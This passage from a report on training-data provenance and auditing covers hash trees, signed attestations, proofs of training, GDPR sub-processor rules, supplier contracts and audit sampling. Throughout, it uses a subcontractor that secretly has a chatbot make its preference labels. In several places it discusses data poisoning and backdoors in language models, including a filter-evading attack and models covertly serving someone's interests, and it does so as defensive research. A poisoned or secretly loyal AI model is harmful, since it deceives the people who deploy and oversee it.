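If somebody flips one choice in batch 31, then L31, N2 and R change, while L29, L30, L32 and N1 stay the same. A laboratory that kept the original leaves can see which batch changed. An auditor who has only R can check batch 31 without seeing the other batches if the laboratory supplies B31, L32 and N1. The auditor computes L31 from B31, combines it with L32 to get N2, then combines N1 with N2 and checks that the result matches R. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. The auditor would need at most six to check one batch in a tree of all 50, or 20 to check one row if each of the million rows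 had its own leaf.

Ali and Cassioli give every cell of a table its own leaf, which includes the column name and row number. In their tests, this located changed cells exactly, but inserting a single row into a 20-row table made all the later rows look altered. The prime vendor's shuffle would likewise make nearly every row look altered. To fix this, the platform could give each row a permanent code before hashing, so that the laboratory can restore the original order before checking the root.

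### Logs, attestations and bills of materials

A firm that keeps its own signed records can later replace them. An append-only log makes this detectable. Its operator adds new entries at the end and regularly publishes a checkpoint, which IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) defines as a description of the log's complete state at some time. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint still contains everything in an earlier one. If subcontractor 31 registers a record in June, it can't secretly replace that record in August if somebody kept the June checkpoint.

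The IETF, which writes internet standards, has also published an architecture for logging signed statements about supply chains. The architecture describes registering a statement as "akin to a notarization procedure". The comparison fits because a notary can confirm who signed a document and when without knowing whether the contents are true.

An attestation is a signed statement that a particular party did a particular thing, tied to specific files by their hashes. Software developers already use in-toto, a framework for attesting to each step of a process, and Sigstore, a service for signing files and logging the signatures. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), each stage of a data pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program stops if the root hash doesn't match.

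A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For an AI model, this includes datasets, code, software libraries and any earlier model it builds on. A reader can use hashes and signatures to compare the list with the files, but they don't show whether the author left something out.

### Recent systems for recording training

TAIBOM, a framework by Safronov and colleagues, links signed records of datasets, code and trained models so that users can trace a model to specific versions of its data. They released a toolkit and compared the design with existing formats on four tasks, including detecting poisoned data, but did not measure speed or cost. Hashes would reveal poison added after signing, but if a subcontractor signed a batch that was already poisoned, its record would still be valid.

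They acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean secure here, because users still have to trust the dataset providers, the signing authorities and the signing infrastructure. They also leave for future work how to withdraw attestations when a dataset turns out to be compromised. A laboratory that found poisoned data in batch 31 would need such a procedure to warn others who rely on the record.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks files before a company may train on them or deploy them. The gate checks signed claims about each file's data, code, settings and security scans, then allows, quarantines or blocks the file. For example, it would quarantine an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when opened. This is a position paper that plans an evaluation but has no results yet. The design sensibly doesn't depend on signed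 records being available or reliable, and it applies stricter checks when they are missing. But a file with complete records and a subtle backdoor could pass, and Tan and colleagues concede that scanning can't fully detect backdoors. A company using the gate would also have to trust its operator and the signers.

In both designs, much of the record depends on what suppliers and developers report. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) instead built a platform that runs the training and writes the record itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an attestation and a bill of materials. Because the platform supplies the dataset to the training run itself, the record is good evidence that the dataset was used.

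Producing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The greater drawback is that the prototype runs only a few pre-approved kinds of job and developers can't use their own code. Users must trust the platform, its software and the single key that signs every record. The platform also doesn't evaluate the data, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say that "malicious but valid datasets" will escape detection.

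Three other systems, Atlas, Laminator and AICert, rely on secure hardware to attest to the training. A laboratory could then run the training itself, but its auditors would have to trust the hardware, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some secure processors.

### Proving which data a laboratory used

A laboratory that won't let an outside platform run its training could try to prove afterwards what it did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem proof-of-training-data. In its approach, the trainer gives a verifier the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

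The trainer must compute a random seed from the hashes of the data and use it to set the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Changing even one example would produce a different order, which makes it very hard to invent an innocent dataset later that fits the same checkpoints. A model predicts data especially well just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether this improvement appears at the expected checkpoint. If it doesn't, the verifier repeats that part of the training. The new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training when the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, not counting any repeated training.

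The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the tests caught several kinds of faked history. But they can miss small additions, and Choi and colleagues say that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. Missing backdoors is a serious gap because a few hundred documents can plant one. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the trainer doesn't know all the data in advance. The verifier has to see the laboratory's data and model. *OVIG* (2026) also relies on repeating parts of the training, after the trainer has published the roots of the dataset and the starting model.

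A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its secret inputs, such as training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The trainer publishes the root of a hash tree whose leaves include each example's source and licence. The trainer then proves that every training step used examples from that tree and followed the declared rules, and combines the proofs into one.

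Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the adapter. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and checking it took less than a fifth of a second. The method made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent. An auditor has to trust the proof software, but not the trainer's account of which committed examples it used. The auditor still has to trust the trainer about sources and licences, since the proof can show that an example was labelled "licensed" but not that anyone granted a licence. The proof also doesn't cover the data used to train the original model.

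### What the checks cost and what they reveal

Hashing is fast enough for most purchased data. Ali and Cassioli took about a second to build a tree for a table of 800 rows and ten columns, or roughly 8,000 cells. At that rate, the example order would take a little over eight minutes if each row had four cells (the request, the two answers and the choice). Pretraining collections can be far larger, and Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only samples of very large ones. But if a firm hashes only 1 per cent of the blocks, somebody who alters a single block at random has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected.

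Zero-knowledge proofs take much more computing time. With 64 comparisons per step, as in Akgül and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the example order takes 15,625 steps. At the speeds they report, one server would need three to six days to prove it. They say that the method extends to preference training but report no timings for it, and their description of the set-up doesn't give the size of the model.

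Training a whole model is harder to prove than training an adapter. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving full training impractical for large language models with current techniques. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove each training step for a model with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 18,000 steps, the number Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2, would take about six months to prove.

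Liang and colleagues therefore have the laboratory prove its model's test score instead. The laboratory first commits to the model, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the proof doesn't reveal the model. The researchers' benchmarks suggest that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof could stop a laboratory from exaggerating a score, but it isn't evidence about the training data.

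A laboratory can publish a root without publishing the data, so confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A simple hash can still leak a short secret. Someone who knows a request and both answers can hash the row with each possible choice and see which hash matches. Adding a secret random number to each row before hashing, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes, prevents this. A public log could also reveal which subcontractors a vendor uses and how busy they are, so the vendor might register them under codes. Outsiders could then check that a record existed and hadn't changed, but not who made it.

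Proving that a laboratory did not use particular data is even harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open challenge for licensed data. The root of the example order might help show that the order was in the training set, but it wouldn't help show that a stolen spreadsheet was left out.

### A signed record for batch 31

In the example order, subcontractor 31 could sign the following record before sending its batch to the platform:

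| Field | Entry | What the laboratory can check |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 31 of 50 | Whether another record uses the same number |
| File hash | SHA-256 hash of the batch | Whether it matches the delivered rows |
| Size | 20,000 comparisons | The number of rows |
| Instructions | Hash of the instruction document | Whether it matches the version the laboratory issued |
| Producer | Subcontractor 31 | Whether the platform lists the signing key under this firm |
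| Workers | 20 employees, listed by code | Nothing |
| Dates of work | 1 to 12 June 2026 | Only whether they precede the log entry |
| Use of AI | None | Nothing |
| Signature | Computed with the firm's private key | Whether it fits the record and the public key |
| Log entry, which the log adds | 15 June 2026 | Whether the record existed by then |

This is much better than the original file, in which no row had any source. But the laboratory holds nothing it can use to check the entries about workers and AI, which matter most to a buyer of human judgement.

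### When the subcontractor lies

Suppose subcontractor 31 is short of staff and passes the whole batch to another firm. Five people there paste each pair of answers into a chatbot and click the one it recommends. A manager at subcontractor 31 receives the choices, writes "20 employees" and "None" in the record, and signs it.

The record is false, but it passes every check. When the batch arrives, the laboratory hashes it, and the hash matches the one in the record. The signature is valid because the firm did sign. The leaf for batch 31 leads to the correct root, and the log has contained the record since 15 June. A platform like AIBoMGen would correctly attest that the batch went into training, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the laboratory trained on exactly these choices.

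The tools have worked correctly, but they only check files against hashes, signatures against keys, and computations against rules. None of them checks the record against what happened in the office. Ali and Cassioli state this limit explicitly. Their system protects against people who alter a file after its owner has registered it, and they leave the problem of a malicious owner for future work.

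The platform could give each worker a key and have them sign every choice. Subcontractor 31 would then need 20 people's keys to fake the record, which is harder than typing a number. But a worker who rents out their account can hand over the key along with the password. Secure hardware could help show which program recorded a click, but not how the person made the choice.

### Whether a signed lie is useful

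Defenders of signed records can reply that a signed statement is useful even if it's false, because it shows who said what and when. Subcontractor 31 can't later claim that it had disclosed the chatbot, or that the platform changed its answer.

The record also makes a lie easier to deal with once somebody discovers it. If a worker at the second firm comes forward, the laboratory can find all 20,000 comparisons from batch 31, remove them and retrain. It can also look up everything else that subcontractor 31 signed.

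I think this reply is right, but the benefits depend on evidence from outside the record. If nobody comes forward, the signed lie may do some harm, because a laboratory with a valid signature has less reason to look further. Signing also won't deter many firms if they are unlikely to get caught. Suppose subcontractor 31 saves $5,000 by lying and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, it will lie unless getting caught would cost it more than $100,000. A small subcontractor might close before paying that much, or say that somebody stole its key.

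It also matters which firm signs which statement. If the prime vendor signs a record stating that 20 employees did the work, it vouches for something it never saw. It would be more accurate for the subcontractor to sign the statement about its staff, the platform to sign the account activity it logged, and the prime vendor to sign the results of its sample check. If subcontractor 31 lied about its staff, its statement might then conflict with the platform's record, which might show only five active accounts on days when 20 people were supposedly at work.

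## What a lab must keep and show for an audit

Subcontractor 31 claimed to have used 20 employees, but the platform recorded five active accounts, a discrepancy somebody would find only by comparing the two. Making such comparisons is an auditor's job. An auditor is someone who did not do the work, who checks a firm's records and conduct against stated requirements and can demand evidence. A laboratory may audit its vendors, and a regulator or an independent firm may audit the laboratory.

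Two tests show whether a lab's records are good enough. In a backward trace, the auditor picks an item from the training data and asks who made it and on what terms. In a forward trace, the auditor names a suspect source and asks for every model the lab trained on data from that source. The lab passes if it can answer within an agreed time, say five working days, and support each step of the trace with a document.

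### The two traces

In the original example order, an auditor who tries to trace row 612,345 back to its source fails immediately because the prime vendor shuffled the file. If every row carried a permanent code and a register linked each batch to its subcontractor, the auditor could follow the row through the platform's log and the subcontractor's roster to a person. But a user wrote the request and a model wrote the two answers, so the lab must also produce the terms the user accepted and the model's name.

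An auditor can't trace every row in a dataset of a million, but can use a random sample to estimate how many are untraceable. If 1 per cent of the rows were untraceable, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. A lab that can trace all 300 therefore probably has fewer than 10,000 untraceable rows. The auditor must choose the sample, because the lab could leave out rows that are hard to trace.

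A forward trace might start when subcontractor 31 admits that it used a chatbot to make its choices. Suppose that by then the lab has trained a scoring model on the whole order, used that model to train two chatbots, and had one of those chatbots write 500,000 demonstrations for a third. Batch 31 influenced all four models, but a search of the third chatbot's training files would miss the connection because they contain none of the batch's rows.

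A laboratory needs a record of what went into each training run. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a chronological, tamper-evident log of everything a company does to a model and who authorised it. For human feedback, the log should cover how the company collected it, the resulting preference datasets and scoring models, and the training runs that used them. They have released a Python library that records such events. The design is meant to let companies link their logs even if each has only part of the information, but the paper illustrates it with invented incidents at a bank and a health system, not with a data vendor.

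### The controls a trace depends on

A trace stops wherever a record or a right is missing, so the two tests imply a list of controls:

| Control | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Register of all subcontractors and their batches | The laboratory can't name the firm behind a batch or find the firm's other batches |
| Duties and inspection rights in every contract | A subcontractor can refuse to show its roster |
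| Worker codes, with the names kept by a third party | The trace stops at the firm, or gives the laboratory every worker's name |
| Source and licence for each batch | Nobody knows which terms applied to a row |
| Unalterable storage | Somebody can rewrite the records once questions begin |
| Two-person approval of changes | One employee can replace a batch alone |
| Retention periods | A firm may delete the answer before anyone asks the question |

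The laboratory has a contract only with the prime vendor, so that contract has to require the prime vendor to impose the same duties on the platform, and to make the platform impose them on its 50 subcontractors. Each contract in the chain should also let the laboratory's auditor directly inspect the firm being hired. If only the platform could inspect subcontractor 31, the laboratory would lose its access when the platform closed or chose not to inspect.

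Some vendors already hold their suppliers to general standards. Scale AI's *Business Partners Code of Conduct* requires the company's suppliers, and any subcontractors who do work for Scale, to provide safe working conditions and protect customers' data. Tracing data through the vendor chain requires more specific duties, such as keeping each roster for a set period and producing it within five days.

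The file might identify workers only by code, recording for example that W-0412 made choice 612,345, while an independent third party keeps the list that links each code to a person. The third party would reveal a name only for reasons fixed in advance, such as a court order or the worker's claim for unpaid wages. It could also tell the laboratory when several codes belong to one person, to expose anyone who voted more than once on the same comparison. Workers should get a new code for each order, because laboratories could otherwise use the codes to compile work histories and share blacklists. If a worker had rented the account from someone else, however, the third party would have the wrong name.

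Recording the source and licence for each batch is enough only if the whole batch came on the same terms. Mixed batches need finer-grained records. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that records for scraped material include a stable web address and a time, and that records for synthetic data include the model that generated each sample. The latter would also be needed for the forward trace to the third chatbot.

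Their report also recommends storage that prevents files from being overwritten, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, regular rehashing to detect changes, and a log of every filter and transformation. These controls protect the data after it arrives, so they would keep subcontractor 31's false record intact. Two-person approval also fails if the second person approves everything without looking. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording exceptions along with approvals, so an auditor could see who accepted a batch without a licence and why.

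Unalterable storage conflicts with a person's right to have their data deleted. The lab can reduce this conflict by encrypting each user's chats with a separate key. If a user asks for deletion, the lab destroys the key, leaving an unreadable file and a record that data was once stored there. Destroying the key does not affect models the lab has already trained on the chats.

The retention period should run from the last use of the data, because a lab may still be using a model years after a vendor delivers the file. The lab could keep the link between rows and worker codes until it retires the last model in the forward trace, and then for a few more years in case of legal claims. Screen images reveal much more about the worker and can be deleted much sooner. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so the third party also needs a date for deleting the names.

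### What Article 28 already requires

EU law already contains a version of the register and the passed-down duties. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor is a firm that processes it on the controller's behalf. A processor may hire a sub-processor for part of the work. If the requests in the example order came from European users' chats, the laboratory would normally be the controller, the prime vendor a processor, and the platform and the 50 subcontractors sub-processors.

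Article 28 of the GDPR requires a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data. The contract between them must describe the processing, its purpose and the kinds of data. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation to hire a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce each new sub-processor so that the controller can object. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on each sub-processor and remains fully liable to the controller if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

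The article doesn't specify how far down the chain a controller has to look. In 2024 the Danish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's privacy regulators, to clarify this. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) states that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor readily available at all times, even when the risk is low. One reason the board gave is that a firm in the middle of the chain may become insolvent or refuse to respond, and the controller then has to contact the next firm itself.

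The controller must check these firms, and should check more closely when the processing could seriously harm people. It can use what its processor tells it and investigate further if something looks incomplete or wrong. It doesn't have to collect every contract further down the chain. The laboratory in the example order would fail the opinion's first requirement because it can't name the platform or any of the subcontractors.

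Article 28 covers only personal data that one party processes for another. A broker that gathers and sells a dataset for its own purposes is usually a controller, so Article 28 gives the customer no right to approve the broker's suppliers. The article also doesn't require a code on each row or a list of the models trained on the data.

### How well buyers follow it

The best evidence on compliance comes from cloud computing. The EDPB's *Use of cloud-based services by the public sector* (2023) combines the findings of 22 privacy regulators that approached about 100 public bodies in 2022. When the regulators asked about sub-processors, many bodies gave no information or pointed to a list on the cloud provider's website. Such a list doesn't show which firms handled a particular customer's data. Some bodies had authorised sub-processors in general but could object to a new one only by ending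 the contract. Others had no Article 28 contract, although the provider was already processing their data.

In the study, only 36 of the 87 bodies that used cloud services, or planned to, monitored the measures meant to protect the data. Most had little bargaining power because they were buying standard products from companies like Microsoft and Amazon. The study shows that a legal right to approve sub-processors does little for a buyer who can't realistically switch providers. Laboratories are in a much stronger position, since a handful of them provide most of a vendor's revenue, and a laboratory that insisted on a list of subcontractors could probably get one.

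LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* describes a 2026 review by DataGrail of 2,400 business software providers, which found that 63.6 per cent did not disclose in their data protection documents that another AI provider processed data for them. DataGrail sells privacy software, so it benefits from alarming results, and the review didn't cover data work. But DataGrail's chief executive also thought it "quite likely" that vendors don't know everything their own suppliers do, as one would expect beyond an accountability horizon.

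An auditor may learn little even from a complete set of contracts. *Getting Critical* (2022), a study of cloud security law, points out that standard contracts often describe the data as whatever the customer chooses to upload, and concludes that this does little to help the provider judge the risk. A data vendor could similarly satisfy a duty to state the source of its data by writing "various lawful sources".

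### What OpenAI asks of its suppliers

OpenAI publishes terms that would give it much of what it needs for a backward trace. Its *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (2023) requires a supplier to list its sub-processors, with their locations and services, within 30 days of signing or whenever OpenAI asks. The supplier must bind each sub-processor to substantially the same duties and give 30 days' notice before a new one handles OpenAI's data. OpenAI can object to the new sub-processor for any reason. If OpenAI enforces these terms, it should at least know which firms its prime vendors hire.

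OpenAI's inspection rights are narrower. It may audit a supplier's facilities and documents when the law or a regulator requires it, or when OpenAI reasonably believes the supplier has broken the agreement. It must normally give ten business days' notice, which would give a dishonest supplier time to alter its records. OpenAI can ask for evidence of compliance at any time, but it relies on the supplier to produce that evidence.

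The addendum could also make tracing harder. When a contract ends, the supplier must delete or return all of OpenAI's data, whichever OpenAI chooses. The addendum defines that data to include information the supplier collects on OpenAI's behalf, which may cover a platform's log of who made each choice. If OpenAI chose deletion without first getting a copy of the log, it would lose that evidence.

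OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated on 15 October, deals with provenance more directly and covers subcontractors and "sub-tier suppliers". They must keep records "sufficient to establish provenance", obtain the necessary licences and consents, and notify OpenAI of gaps. They must not conceal human involvement or synthetic generation, so subcontractor 31 would clearly be in breach. But "sufficient" doesn't specify whether the records have to identify a firm, a batch or a row.

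Under the code's section on minerals, hardware suppliers should support reasonable traceability to smelters, refiners or other control points. A smelter is a sensible place to check because it combines ore from many mines, after which nobody can tell by looking which mine the metal came from. The worker platform is in a similar position in the example order because it is the last firm that knows which subcontractor made each choice.

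OpenAI also requires suppliers to give subcontracted and platform workers a way to report problems, and it runs a reporting service that accepts anonymous concerns. Workers could use the service to tell OpenAI about things that no record would show, such as a manager telling people to use a chatbot. However, a worker who knows only a project's code name may not realise that OpenAI is the client. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition that advises companies on data work, suggests asking vendors how workers can report their working conditions "to the vendor or to a third party". A third party could take reports on any project, even from workers who don't know who the client is.

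It isn't clear from OpenAI's supplier requirements how often the company checks that suppliers meet them. OpenAI requires a security risk assessment at least once a year, but suppliers can do it themselves.

### How many rows to inspect

A laboratory that can trace every row still needs a reason to suspect one of them. It could have reviewers inspect rows at random, and their chance of finding at least one bad row is

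P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

where N is the number of rows, k is the number of bad ones and n is the number inspected. The fraction k/N is the chance that one random row is bad, so (1 − k/N)^n is the chance that all n inspected rows are good. The formula assumes that reviewers might draw the same row twice, which makes almost no difference in a file this large.

Suppose the example order contains 250 bad rows. In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, though nobody has shown that 250 rows would be enough in preference data. If reviewers check 1,000 rows, they have only a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one bad row. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they need to check about 12,000.

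If all 250 bad rows come from one subcontractor, one in 80 of its rows is bad, compared with one in 4,000 across the whole dataset. If the laboratory already suspects that subcontractor, 240 checks are enough. If it doesn't know which subcontractor to suspect, it has to make 240 checks at each of the 50, which again comes to 12,000.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad row they see. If they miss half, the effect is the same as halving the number of bad rows:

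| Where the reviewers look | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| One suspect subcontractor | 240 | 480 |
| All 50 subcontractors in turn | 12,000 | 24,000 |

At the workers' pace of 100 comparisons a day, one person would need 120 working days to do 12,000 checks and about two and a half days to do 240. Records are therefore valuable partly because they can identify a suspect with little work, as the platform's log would with subcontractor 31.

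Although a single reviewer misses many bad rows, finding the first one takes fewer reviews if reviewers check different rows than if two people check each row. If two reviewers' mistakes are independent, together they miss only a quarter of the bad rows, and checking 16,000 rows gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But that takes 32,000 reviews, compared with 24,000 with one review per row.

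The lab can measure the miss rate by planting known bad rows, a method Banerjee and Aarne recommend for testing automated filters. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted rows, they probably miss about half of similar bad rows, though they may miss a larger share of an attacker's rows. The lab must remove the planted rows before training.

After the lab finds one bad row, 249 more remain in the file. If each row carries codes for the worker and subcontractor it came from, the lab can look for the rest first among the 1,000 rows from the same worker, then among the 20,000 from the same subcontractor.

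### Filters and complete tracking

Sampling may still be useful when automated filters examine every row, because even a very good filter may not be enough for web data. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned material. To get the equivalent of 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.00029 per cent of the training data.

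The same reasoning is more encouraging for purchased data, because an order is much smaller. To get 250 rows past such a filter, an attacker would have to poison 250,000 of the order's million rows, which is more than 12 subcontractors produce in total. If the filter caught only 99 per cent of poisoned rows, a subcontractor that poisoned all 20,000 of its rows would still get only about 200 through.

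Real filters may be far less accurate than this. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. If a filter catches 50 per cent of bad rows, the attacker needs only 500 of them. Filters also discard good data by mistake, and the report acknowledges that its storage and approval measures would slow down a laboratory's work.

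Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating data from outside suppliers, such as Scale AI, "with heightened scrutiny". They suspect that laboratories worry more about strangers than insiders, and so vet the data for later training less carefully than web data. They consider how a vendor could convincingly prove the integrity of its data to be still a research question, and suggest chain-of-custody records that an auditor can check, or cryptographic guarantees of provenance.

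Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three possible levels of protection against secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves somebody's interests. Under Plan A, the highest, the company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits the finished model, and tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B leaves out the tracking, and Plan C includes only the model audit. The author suspects the leading companies are at Plan C.

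The note was published on 7 January 2026. Its author describes it as rough, and the remark about current practice is a guess. It proposes experiments in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect the poisoning, but it has no results yet. The author would put about 55 per cent of new research effort into Plan B and 40 per cent into Plan A, because companies may develop dangerous systems before they can track everything. But they expect Plan B to be inadequate in the long run.

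Plan A mainly defends against data that someone adds to training without a record. Poisoned data from a vendor would arrive through the normal process, and the company would record it along with everything else. Saving the data would still help, because auditors could search it once they knew what to look for. In the note, provenance is a possible addition if Plan A proves too weak. It seems more urgent for a lab that buys much of its data, because with a complete archive but no source labels, auditors could trace where a given file was used but not where a given subcontractor's data was used.

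### Surveillance, secrecy and cost

Workers could reasonably fear that audits will bring more surveillance. Outlier's contributors have already complained about trackers and repeated identity checks, and a platform could justify almost any monitoring as evidence for an auditor. But neither trace requires recording the worker's screen, and a backward trace needs a link between a row and a code.

A claim that a person, not a chatbot, made the choices is hard to check without intruding on workers, because the best evidence comes from the work session. A platform could limit the intrusion by recording only a few randomly chosen sessions, telling workers in advance that this may happen, and deleting the recordings after review. OpenAI's supplier code requires monitoring to be lawful, disclosed and proportionate, which seems to permit such recording but not sending workers' data to advertisers.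 Workers should also be able to use the records. For example, the log that connects W-0412 to a choice could help prove that the platform owes that person for the hours.

Vendors worry more about trade secrets, such as their lists of subcontractors, whom a laboratory could hire directly. For data without personal information, an independent auditor could hold the list and report only whether the traces succeeded. This won't work for personal data in Europe, because the EDPB expects the controller to have the names itself. The laboratory could instead promise not to hire the subcontractors directly for two years.

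New York City's experience suggests that a lab should agree on access with its vendors before an audit begins. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers to get yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish summaries. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that the law puts every duty on the employer, and that vendors may refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. An employer can be responsible for auditing software that it isn't allowed to inspect. A lab would be in the same position if it promised a regulator that it could trace data back through its vendors without having the right to inspect them.

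Small subcontractors have a stronger complaint about cost. If the platform pays 50 cents for each comparison and subcontractor 31 gets $10,000 for its batch, a $5,000 outside inspection would take half of that. A large competitor could spread the same cost over many batches. If every subcontractor had to pay for an inspection, the smallest would probably leave the market.

Random inspections paid for by the laboratory would avoid most of this. Visiting five of the 50 subcontractors would cost $25,000, or 5 per cent of the $500,000 that the platform pays them. Each firm would have a 10 per cent chance of a visit per order, and a 65 per cent chance of at least one visit over ten orders. The routine records cost less, because the platform can attach codes and log times automatically for all 50 firms.

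### Whether audits turn into paperwork

The most serious objection is that firms will produce the documents and change nothing else. Experience with New York's law gives this some support. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which only 5 per cent of employers had posted the required audit reports. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but an outsider couldn't tell. They also cite an analysis of 116 filed audits, which found widespread under-reporting, with missing demographic data and unclear methods. Hiring software differs from training data, but both come through chains of vendors in which the accountable firm often lacks the information it needs.

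A trace test is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a request for a policy or a summary. The auditor chooses the row, so the laboratory can't prepare one good example in advance, and a missing link is obvious to both sides. The laboratory can also easily publish the result without revealing secrets. The public would learn more from "The auditor drew 300 rows and traced 285 of them to a worker and a licence" than from a statement that the laboratory takes provenance seriously.

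A firm could still pass the audit with false records, as subcontractor 31 would if its roster named an employee who had never seen row 612,345. Besides comparing the roster with the platform's log, the auditor could have the third party that keeps the names ask a few of the 20 employees what they were working on in the first week of June. Employees might lie to protect the firm they depend on for work, so the third party should ask them privately and leave their names out of its report.
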